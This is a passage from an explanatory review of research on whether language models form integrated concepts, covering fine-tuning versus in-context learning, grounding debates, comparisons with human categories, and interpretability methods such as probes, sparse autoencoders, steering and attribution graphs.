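On the fictional celebrities, the model again got almost no reversals right after fine-tuning, but it got nearly all of them right with the whole training set in the prompt. It also did much better on syllogisms when the text was in the prompt. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model drew some correct inferences from the syllogisms, but the researchers suspect that word associations were enough for the easier ones.

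The most relevant test for definitions used a system of 110 categories copied from the real world, with nonsense words in place of real ones. The training documents might state that gruds (dogs) are a kind of abme (mammal) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded). The model should then infer that gruds are rony. With fine-tuning alone, the model scored above chance on reversals in this system, probably because it could infer the answer from other facts about gruds.

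The hardest questions were about categories for which the training documents gave only one fact, the larger category each belonged to. Answering them is close to learning a word from a short definition and working out what follows. Fine-tuned models did badly, and putting the documents in the prompt barely helped. However, for their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of the documents to keep the prompt manageable, which may have left out the one fact needed to answer.

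Treutlein and colleagues had found the opposite overall, with fine-tuning working better than putting examples in the prompt on all five of their tasks. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A model can reverse a statement in the prompt by finding one sentence and turning it around, but to recognise Paris from a list of distances it has to combine many numbers, and the researchers didn't let it reason in writing. They also gave it at most 200 examples in the prompt, compared with thousands in training. Stated information is therefore easier for a model to use when it is in the prompt, while training can be better for extracting a pattern from many examples.

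### Learning a procedure from its definition

*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating recitation from use. The researchers generated short programs that turn one whole number into another and gave them made-up names. A model that has memorised a program's code can recite it, but to use it, the model has to work out the result for a new number without seeing the code.

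Training on the code alone gave little or no ability to do this. Cook and colleagues then tried training the model in two stages, first on the code and worked examples of 100 other programs, then on the code of 100 new programs without examples. Qwen3-14B ran the new programs correctly 37% of the time. After the first stage, a program's code was about as useful to the model as up to 100 worked examples.

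So the model had to learn how definitions relate to use, and could then apply what it learned to new definitions. Reversing the order of the stages also worked. Models that first memorised all the programs and later practised running only some of them could then run others they had never practised.

The researchers got a similar result with invented grammars, where a definition might require the verb to come first and adjectives to follow nouns. After only one of the two stages, the model's sentences were about as likely to be grammatical as random strings of words, but after both it did far better, without any intermediate reasoning. We would expect this kind of change in behaviour if the model had an integrated concept, although the researchers tested only whether it could produce sentences, not whether it could recognise or correct them.

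Accuracy of 37% is also modest. The same models were more reliable when the code was in the prompt, so a large part of the difficulty is retrieving or reconstructing the program rather than carrying out its steps.

### Teaching a concept through one new token

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, changed as little of the model as possible. They added one new token to the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and replaced a concept's name with it in a set of definitions. Then they adjusted only the token's embedding, the list of numbers with which it enters the model. If e is the embedding and dᵢ is the i-th definition, training minimises:

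loss(e) = −Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | e)

Everything in the model except the embedding stays fixed, so any new behaviour has to come from abilities the model already had. The same embedding, a small list of numbers, has to fit several definitions, which should make it less likely to store any one of them word for word.

One concept was recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. If the pupil says "she like reading", the teacher might reply, "She likes reading. What kind of books?" Sastre and Rosá trained the token on eight definitions and then told the model to use the technique in conversations with learners.

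| Instruction to the model | Recasts when the pupil made a mistake | Corrections when the pupil made none |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of correction | 23.3% | 7.7% |
| Use the technique (new token) | 62.3% | 53.9% |
| Don't use the technique (new token) | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| Use "recasting" (ordinary word) | 16.7% | 70.3% |
| Use "recasting", with all the definitions in the prompt | 94.0% | 90.1% |

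The most informative comparison is between the new token and the ordinary word, because the instructions were otherwise the same. With the token, the model produced far more recasts, so definitions alone had taught it something it could apply. But it also "corrected" over half of the sentences that were already right. It had learned the form of a recast better than it had learned when to use one.

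Results were weaker for a second concept, hallucination (confident but false statements by a language model). Telling the model not to produce hallucinations, with the token in place of the word, reduced false answers from 28.7% to 21.9%, mainly because the model declined more questions. Using the ordinary word worked slightly better, reducing false answers to 19.1%.

Sastre and Rosá also invented a landmark, the Austral Tower in Montevideo, and trained a token on a 35-page article about it. The model could then describe the tower in general terms and joke about it, but it made up the builder's name and the height. In one test, it gave Buenos Aires a higher probability than Montevideo as the location. The training text included the words "Austral Tower" in brackets after each use of the token, so the model may have learned little more than that the token referred to a famous tower in that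 region.

The analogies are the weakest evidence. The model answered with the Statue of Liberty when asked what New York is related to in the way that Montevideo is related to the tower. It also completed "crystal is to the tower what stone is to" with a cathedral. Both answers are sensible, but these were the only two prompts, and "New York" and "stone" suggest the answers by themselves. Sastre and Rosá would need to show that the model answers differently without the trained token.

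### Recognising facts, recalling them and changing them

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked recall and recognition separately as models learned. They invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight models on ten wordings of each. At each stage, they tested recall by asking for the cure, and recognition by asking whether a suggested cure was right.

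Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall fell sharply, while recognition declined more slowly. People also find it easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model lacks something people have. But it means that a model can correctly answer "yes" at a stage of learning when it can't yet give a correct definition.

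The same gap appears in commercial models. In a sample of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled about half the scores. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. Adjusting for guessing lowers that average to 68%, which is still higher than its recall rate.

Davidson and colleagues rewrote all the training sentences about a fact with a new answer and continued training. The models gave the new answer when asked to recall the fact, but when asked to judge suggested answers, they tended to accept both the new one and the old one. A model with one coordinated piece of knowledge should have changed its recall and its judgments together.

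Some of these cases are less contradictory than they look, because a disease can have two cures and the new text included no claim that the old one had stopped working. Hit songs provide a cleaner test because only one song holds each place in the Billboard chart in a given week. Recent GPT and Gemini models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same place in a neighbouring week than if it was another song from the top ten. They may have been judging partly by whether the pairing of song and place seemed familiar.

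Research on knowledge editing raises the same issue. An editor tries to change one fact in a trained model, sometimes by altering its weights directly. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also answer that the tower is in Italy. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Kevin Meng and others in which an edit changed a fact in one direction but not in reverse. Treutlein and colleagues write that their models, unlike those in earlier editing studies, applied new knowledge to other tasks. One likely reason is that City 50337 had no previous location, while an edit to the Eiffel Tower conflicts with what the model has already learned about Paris.

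### What variety in training adds

Training on more wordings of the same statement does not always make a model's knowledge more flexible. GPT-3 could not reverse a sentence after training on thirty versions of it, because all thirty kept the same order. But varied wording was essential in an experiment by Cook and colleagues, who introduced each program's code with one of 20 different prompts. Without this variety, the models did not learn to run the programs properly.

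Where the name appears helps reconcile these findings. Cook and colleagues put each program's name before its code in training and used the name in the test question, so the model could go from name to definition, as it had learned to do. Berglund and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Llama models on instructions. On questions they hadn't practised, the models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time if it gave the question before the answer, but less than 7% of the time if the answer came first. The pattern has exceptions, since Treutlein and colleagues report that their models could also name the function that matched a given rule.

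Training on varied uses of a fact helps more. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rewrite its training texts, reverse the statements and spell out what followed from them. Fine-tuning on this enlarged set greatly improved the results and often worked better than putting the original texts in the prompt. The additions used no outside information, so the model was capable of all these inferences. But it had to make them before fine-tuning, and some of the reversals it wrote were statements it was later tested on. Splitting the rewritten sentences into separate training examples also helped. The model probably learns less from predicting a sentence when the previous one already reveals it.

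Varied training therefore makes knowledge available from more starting points, as we would expect if the model had either an integrated concept or a collection of separately practised skills. Correct answers are consistent with both, but researchers could distinguish them by changing the definition later. For example, they could teach a model one of Cook's grammars until it could write, judge and correct sentences, and then train it on a new definition that puts the verb in a different position. If the model followed the new rule in all three tasks without further practice, the three abilities would very probably share the same knowledge.

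## Comparisons with human concepts, and what text alone leaves out

In the training experiments, models learned new terms from text and could sometimes use them in new ways. Some researchers argue that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, however well it uses the words. Others compare what models and people know about ordinary things such as tomatoes, robins and furniture to find out what text leaves out.

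### Whether text can supply meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define the form of language as whatever anyone can observe of it, such as marks on a page or sounds. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) Meaning is the relation between these forms and something outside language, namely what people intend to convey. They write it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

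Understanding an expression means working out the communicative intention it conveys. Bender and Koller argue that a program that receives only expressions has no evidence about which intentions those expressions can convey.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates the limits of learning from text alone with a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. It knows no English, but it learns to predict one castaway's messages so well that it can cut the cable and take his place. It manages small talk well, but then the other castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it sends back a compliment it has seen before. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help.

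It is hard to dispute that Bender and Koller's octopus, which learns language only from intercepted messages, could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. They also predict that its messages will eventually expose it as an impostor, but this prediction now looks weaker. When they asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, for help against a bear, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current commercial models answer such requests sensibly. The argument covers only systems that learn purely by predicting text, so these answers don't refute it. Developers now also train models on pictures, on people's ratings of their answers and on whether their code runs, and Bender and Koller accept that additional information could teach a model some meaning.

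The line between form and other evidence is also hard to draw. In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub. They say it could not run a program, because its training data does not show what programs do. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which list inputs and their expected outputs. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. Cook and colleagues' experiments count against this reply, because their models learned to run programs from worked examples in ordinary text. However, those models started with a good deal of programming knowledge.

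*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role, and that meaning doesn't depend on a link to objects. There is no object to point to for "justice", and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the stamps people have seen. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, we would still call them stamps because of their relation to payment and delivery, since people would buy them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. Similarly, students learn from the equation f = m·a how force relates to mass and acceleration, and they can think about force without knowing what it ultimately consists of.

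Text could reveal these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a mathematical result that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. These comparisons suggest that intuition is a poor guide to what can be inferred from text. They don't show that any particular model has inferred these relations. Piantadosi and Hill treat whether a model has done so as a question about how its internal states relate to each other.

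They also grant that reference is part of some concepts, so the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut. Havlík (2023) goes further in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* and argues that even theories based on inference require some contact with the world. The role of "cat" includes the step from seeing an animal to saying "this is a cat" and the step from hearing about a cat to doing something. A model that receives only text can move from sentence to sentence but cannot take either step.

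Learning only from text is a bigger limitation for some concepts than for others. Haiku and payoff matrices consist of symbols, so a model that reads text encounters actual examples and can learn to classify them. It encounters coconuts only through descriptions. Rhyme is in between, since it depends on sounds that spelling only partly shows.

Another reply to Bender and Koller, which *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen, is that a speaker can refer to a thing without having had personal contact with it. Most people have had no contact with the mathematician Peano, but they can refer to him because they belong to a community that has used his name for generations. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. A photocopier also passes on the name "Peano" without referring to anyone, so the argument needs an account of what a model does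 beyond copying. Specialists in language processing were divided in a 2022 survey, with about half agreeing that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### The ambiguity barrier

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, tries to settle the dispute with a more formal argument. He describes a language as a map from a set of concepts K to a set of words W, with one word for each concept:

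L: K → W

People learn concepts, words and the map between them. A language model receives only the words and learns P, the probability of each word in each context. Nissani imagines a community of intelligent ants whose concepts, K′, are entirely different from ours, K. The ants have as many concepts as we do, and their words follow one another with the same probabilities. If we respell their words to match ours, their texts look just like ours. A model that has learned P therefore cannot tell whether a word stands for something in K or in K′. Nissani concludes that words have no meaning for the model.

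For example, no amount of reading would show a model which side "left" is. In a mirror image of our world, people would use "left" for the side we call "right". Their hearts would still be on the side they call left, and most of them would still write with the hand they call right, so their books could match ours word for word.

The argument works for reference, but few people dispute that part of Bender and Koller's case. The mirror world's texts match ours because it has the same structure as our world. Nissani needs a community whose concepts have nothing in common with ours, and he supports its possibility only with the slogan "what exists, is possible". The fact that some concepts produce the probabilities P does not show that completely different ones could. If the ants' concepts related to each other exactly as ours do, Piantadosi and Hill could answer that those concepts share the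 most important part of their meaning with ours.

Nissani also takes it as evident that language models contain nothing like the set K, though researchers can investigate whether they do. Even with the ambiguity, a model could have an integrated concept in the sense used here. A model that couldn't tell which side was left could still define the word, correct wrong directions and work out that two left turns leave a driver facing the opposite way.

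### From a description to a word

A reverse dictionary takes a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and returns the word, "moon". *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this task to study a version of Llama 3 70B trained only to predict text. The prompt gave example descriptions with the right words, then a new description. The researchers checked the model's answer and recorded the activations that produced it. The model gave the exact word for 79.5% of the objects with one example in the prompt, and for 89.5% with 24 examples.

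To test whether the model was copying from its prompt, the researchers included the description they were about to ask about, paired with a false label such as a random word. When this was the only example, the model repeated the false label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word. The researchers think the other concepts helped it infer the meaning. A simpler explanation is that the extra examples made it clear that the task was to name the thing described. Either way, with those examples the model was not just looking up the description in its prompt.

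The researchers also calculated how similar the activations were for each pair of objects, and compared this pattern between prompts. The pattern from a prompt with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the pattern from a prompt with 120, where 1 would be a perfect match. We would expect a steady pattern if the model tracks the same concept across contexts. But every prompt was a list of descriptions and words, and a different task might have produced a different pattern.

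They then used the activations to predict human judgments. FastText, in the last column, is an older program that gives each word one fixed list of numbers.

| Human judgment | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| How similar two words are in meaning (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Which of three objects is the odd one out (accuracy) | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Which category an object belongs to (accuracy) | 90.6% | 77.9% |

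Guessing would pick the odd one out a third of the time. People disagree, so even an ideal predictor would get only about 67.7% right. The score from Llama's activations was therefore a little over halfway between guessing and the best possible score.

A fixed measure of similarity can't capture everything people know about an object. A cheetah, for example, ranks near the top among animals for speed but closer to the middle for size. Ningyu Xu and colleagues used a language model to predict people's ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as the speed of animals. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, and the weakest was for the age of clothing. The model's knowledge of an object can support different comparisons in different contexts.

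The model's odd-one-out choices were worst where people had relied on colour or texture. The researchers point out that people born blind learn about colour mainly through inference, and that their knowledge of it differs markedly from sighted people's. Text may contain too little of this information, or none.

### Words a model recognises but cannot produce

Even with 24 examples, Llama missed about one word in ten. A model might miss a word because it lacks the concept, or because it has the concept but can't find the word. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the second case to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. They gave six models 1,503 English definitions and 903 Chinese ones, reworded so that they didn't match a dictionary entry. A word counted as a failure only if the model missed it in all 21 attempts. The models failed on 15–29% of the English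 words and 57–72% of the Chinese words.

One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, without consulting others. The correct word was "unilateralism", but Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times. It did pick "unilateralism" from four options, whatever their order, and it produced the word in all 20 attempts when given the first letter.

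Among the failures with a clear result, models recognised about 11 English words for every one they didn't. Multiple choice exaggerates their knowledge, because a model can choose whichever option best fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, models chose it 28–41% of the time. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on four of the models, which used harder options and required the model to define the word correctly. This lowered the English ratio from 10:1 to about 4:1. The harshest count treated a word as unrecognised if the model failed or gave an unclear result on either test. By that count, the ratio was 1.7:1 in English, and in Chinese unrecognised words outnumbered recognised ones.

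The first-letter test gives better evidence because it offers no options. In Chinese, the hint was the first character. The table shows how often models produced a word they had missed.

| Hint | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None, with 20 further attempts | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Some definitions fit more than one word, so a letter might help only by showing which of several good answers the researchers wanted. Three people checked 640 of the English words, and a majority judged 330 of them to be the only right answer for their definitions. For these words, the correct letter raised the success rate by 50.5 percentage points, about the same as for the full set.

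It is less clear how the letter helps. The model may have nearly retrieved the word, or it may have searched for a word that fits both clues, as a person does with a crossword. Xia and colleagues say their controls can't distinguish these explanations. But both explanations require the model to know the word and enough of its meaning to match it to the definition. Failing to name a concept is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it, just as failing to reverse a fact was in Berglund and colleagues' experiments.

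The models were much worse than people at noticing when a word was on the tip of their tongue. They were about equally likely to report this state whether or not they could recognise the word. The researchers did not test people on the same words, so the study can't show whether people would have forgotten fewer.

### Choosing the odd one out

The odd-one-out judgments that Ningyu Xu and colleagues tried to predict come from a large project on how people think about objects. A person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food, but may pair the milk with the third object if it is wine.

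The project covers 1,854 objects, from aardvark to zucchini, which make about a billion possible sets of three. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) puts the human data at 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, so researchers have to estimate the rest. The usual method, which *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) describes, gives each object a list of numbers that are zero or positive, with as many as possible close to zero. If xᵢ is the list for object i, the probability that people pair i with j when the third object is k is:

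exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

The product xᵢ·xⱼ is large when both objects have high numbers in the same positions. A computer adjusts the numbers until they predict the observed choices. Researchers then look at which objects score highly in each position, and they can label a position "animal-related" if those objects are all animals.

Changde Du and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the choices of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they obtained stable lists of 66 numbers for people and for each model. The positions in the models' lists were also easy to interpret, and included perceptual qualities such as "fine-grained pattern" as well as kinds of object. The models' lists corresponded closely to the human ones and matched activity in parts of the human brain that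 respond selectively to faces or to places.

These lists summarise choices the models made, so they describe behaviour, whereas a pattern in a model's activations might have no effect on what the model does. But the lists cover only one kind of choice, and a list can predict a model's choices without existing inside the model. The match with brain activity adds less than it may seem, since any good summary of which objects are alike should help predict the response of a brain region that favours certain kinds of object.

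### Smelling, tasting and moving

People also know what it is like to smell a flower or kick a ball. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this knowledge models have. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales, using the same instructions that people had received in two earlier projects. Seven scales were general, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six covered how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five covered how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

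The researchers then compared how well each model agreed with individual people and how well people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse than people.

| Scales | GPT-4 | All four models together |
|---|---|---|
| General | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

Only GPT-4 had any successes on the senses and movement. Its ratings for sight and touch agreed with individual people's ratings slightly better than people's ratings agreed with each other. But a model that gives roughly average answers has an advantage in this comparison, because one person's unusual ratings lower their agreement with everyone else, so the result doesn't mean GPT-4 knew more about touch than people did.

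The researchers also compared the models with people on which words had similar ratings across all the scales of one kind. The two OpenAI models matched people almost as well on the senses as on the general scales, but much less well on movement. Google's models did poorly on both the senses and movement. Knowledge of movement may depend on having a body, or writers may have little reason to mention what their legs and torso are doing. The results fit either explanation. GPT-4's training on images may account for some of its lead over GPT-3.5, though the two models differ in many other ways.

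These scales measure what a model knows about human experience. A low score is evidence that the model's concept of a flower is poorer than ours in one respect, but the model might still define a flower correctly, recognise one from a description and infer that it needs water.

### Typical and untypical members

People regard some members of a category as better examples than others. For instance, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have this graded structure. It compared human ratings from classic psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, with the internal numbers of more than 40 models.

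When the researchers used a computer to group the items by these numbers, the groups resembled the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. The researchers also tested typicality by measuring how close a model's numbers for an item such as "robin" were to its numbers for "bird", and checking whether the closest items were the ones people considered typical. For most models of the kind behind today's chatbots, closeness correlated only weakly with typicality, at below 0.15.

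Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress their knowledge efficiently and lose the finer distinctions that people keep. They score a set of categories with a formula in which lower is better:

score = (information about an item that its category gives) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their category)

Human categories scored worse than the computer's groupings, but they were almost bound to. The distances used for scoring come from the model's own numbers, and the computer formed its groups by making those same distances as small as possible. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether people and models organise their knowledge differently.

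The typicality result is also hard to interpret. The main figures come from the input layer, before the model has processed the words, although the correlations were even weaker at the layers that separated the categories best. A model may also encode that robins are typical birds in some way other than closeness to the word "bird".

Researchers get much better results when they ask the model directly. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate the typicality of members of eight categories from 1 to 10. They compared its rankings with how readily people name each item when asked to list fruits, sports and so on. The average correlation was 0.74 in French, 0.69 in English, 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese, where the human data came from children. *Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts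 Using GPT-4* (Le Mens and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that GPT-4's judgments of how typical a book is of its genre agreed well with people's.

Shani and colleagues could not have included GPT-4o-mini because its weights aren't public. Asking their 40 models directly about typicality would show whether those models' answers also reflect it better than the distances do.

When models have to come up with an example, they give the most typical one too often. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports that when 105 models were asked for a tree, 95% of their answers were oak, whereas only 31% of people named it first. The procedures differed, since people listed as many trees as they could and models gave a single word. Across the categories, 92% of the models' answers were ones that at least one person had given. The models seem to have learned which answers people give, but their answers vary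 far less than people's do.

### What resemblance to people can show

The older programs in these studies, such as Word2Vec and GloVe, are a useful control. They store one fixed list of numbers for each word, based on the words that appear near it in text. In the tests by Shani and colleagues, Word2Vec and GloVe matched human categories about as well as modern language models did. FastText's numbers were enough to sort 78% of the objects correctly. None of these programs can define a word, answer a question or correct a mistake. Simple statistics of word use can therefore produce human-like categories, so finding such categories in a language model isn't enough to show that it has the concepts.

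Ningyu Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that language models writing ordinary text may not use the structure that the reverse-dictionary task brings out. They did find that models whose structure was closer to Llama 3 70B's also did better on tests of understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. We would expect this if models used the structure, but larger models with more training data tend to do better on both measures whether or not they use it.

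A model's differences from people are also weak evidence, because people differ from one another. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) reviews evidence that people disagree about what defines a concept and which things fall under it, and mostly don't realize they disagree. A model's idea of furniture may differ from the average person's and still be within the normal human range.

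A more informative comparison tests whether the same structure appears when a person or model uses a concept in different tasks. Suresh and colleagues (2023) did this with 30 items in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They estimated how people and models organised the items, once from the features listed for each item and once from choices of which two words were closer in meaning. The two estimates agreed for people but not for the models of the time. In a passage that the forum post *conceptual coherence for concrete categories* quotes, they suggest that people have a common conceptual "core", which comes from sensing and acting, while a model's representation of a word depends on the surrounding text.

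Ningyu Xu and colleagues later found a pattern in Llama 3 70B that changed little from one prompt to another, which weakens this explanation. However, they varied the examples and not the task. If a current model's feature lists, similarity judgments and reverse-dictionary activations all arranged objects in the same way, that would be much better evidence of an integrated concept than a match with people on any one of them. Even then, researchers would need to alter the model's internal state to rule out that it stores separate copies of the same information.

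## Finding and altering concepts inside a model

A model with one piece of knowledge about haiku and a model with five separate pieces could answer every question identically. To tell them apart, researchers look for the concept in the model's activations, then alter it and see whether the answers change.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model registers that a poem is a haiku can record its activations for a few thousand poems, label the poems herself, and train a probe to predict her labels. The simplest kind of probe is linear:

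P(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and A and b are numbers that training adjusts. Ah + b gives a score for each label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe labels new poems correctly, the activations must contain information that distinguishes haiku from other poems.

However, a probe also learns, and it may learn the task without much help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how serious this problem was for ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to read the part of speech of each word from ELMo's activations. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. ELMo could not have learned anything about random labels, so a probe could succeed on this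 control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small network was slightly more accurate at labelling parts of speech, but it was almost as good at memorising random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy reveals little about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks more informative. The linear probe was 0.6 percentage points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because individual words are easier to recognise there.

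*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. The control task always gives a word the same label, whereas a word like "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The best way to do the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it unlike any real language task.

Researchers can avoid this objection by designing a control to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when researchers copied them into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only how early a state came. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels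 shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so they had detected more than position.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. But a model can encode a property without using it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement by splitting a model's activations into features, which are directions or patterns that stand for something. Researchers can't simply examine the activations one number at a time, because a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than there are numbers in their activations, so the concepts have to overlap.

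A typical sparse autoencoder works in two steps:

z = TopK(ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c))

x̂ = W₂z + b

The first step calculates a score for each of many features from the activations x. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and TopK keeps only a fixed number of the highest scores. The second step uses the remaining features to reconstruct the activations as x̂. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to reduce the relative error, ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖². Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, many features come to represent something a person can recognise. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

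Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2024 to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to many descriptions and pictures of the bridge, but as Beckmann and Queloz explain, a feature for bridges or famous landmarks would have done so too. Templeton and colleagues therefore checked that its strongest responses were only to the Golden Gate Bridge. Other features were more abstract, such as one that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, apparently as ways of getting from place to place.

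Beckmann and Queloz also describe an "eye" feature that Tarng and colleagues found in 2025. It responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the emoticon ":)", and to code that draws eyes. Dictionary definitions of an eye don't mention colons, so this feature is hard to explain as a memorised definition.

Different models may share a list of features. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one autoencoder on four models from different developers, each with about a billion weights. Each model had its own W₁ and W₂, but all four used the same features. The shared autoencoder explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for autoencoders trained separately on each model. When features were selected for each model separately, their strengths also agreed across models much better than the strengths of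 matched features from separate autoencoders. Descriptions of the shared features in one model also applied in another.

Some of this agreement comes from the training, which made the four models use the same selection of features and rewarded features that could rebuild one model's activations from another's. By contrast, two ordinary autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn mostly different features. A list of features therefore depends partly on the tool that produced it, and a neat feature for "haiku" in one list would not prove that the model stores its knowledge of haiku in one place.

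### Steering and patching

Researchers can test whether a feature matters by changing it. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction v to the activations:

h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. In patching, researchers replace some of the activations in one run of the model with activations from another run, such as one whose prompt mentioned a different city.

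Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the feature to produce its output. That seems right, but the result is weak evidence of what kind of knowledge the feature contributes, because with such a strong increase, a feature that only made the model mention the bridge could have had the same effect.

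A better test is to change a concept and check whether the model's conclusion changes correctly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers then suppressed a group of features for Texas and added features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. The model had therefore used Texas as a step in getting from Dallas to Austin. But the researchers also found direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined this inference with a shortcut that skipped Texas.

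### From symptoms to a disease

To find the features behind an answer, Lindsey and colleagues draw an attribution graph. They build a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for most of the original model's processing. For one prompt, they trace which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. They then remove the weak links and group related features by hand. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original, which they test by changing the same features in the original model.

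Their clearest example for the question of concepts is medical. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. It chose visual disturbances, and its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The graph looked roughly like this:

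```
pregnancy, blood pressure, pain, headache, liver results
                          |
                          v
                     preeclampsia
                          |
                          v
        visual disturbances, protein in the urine
```

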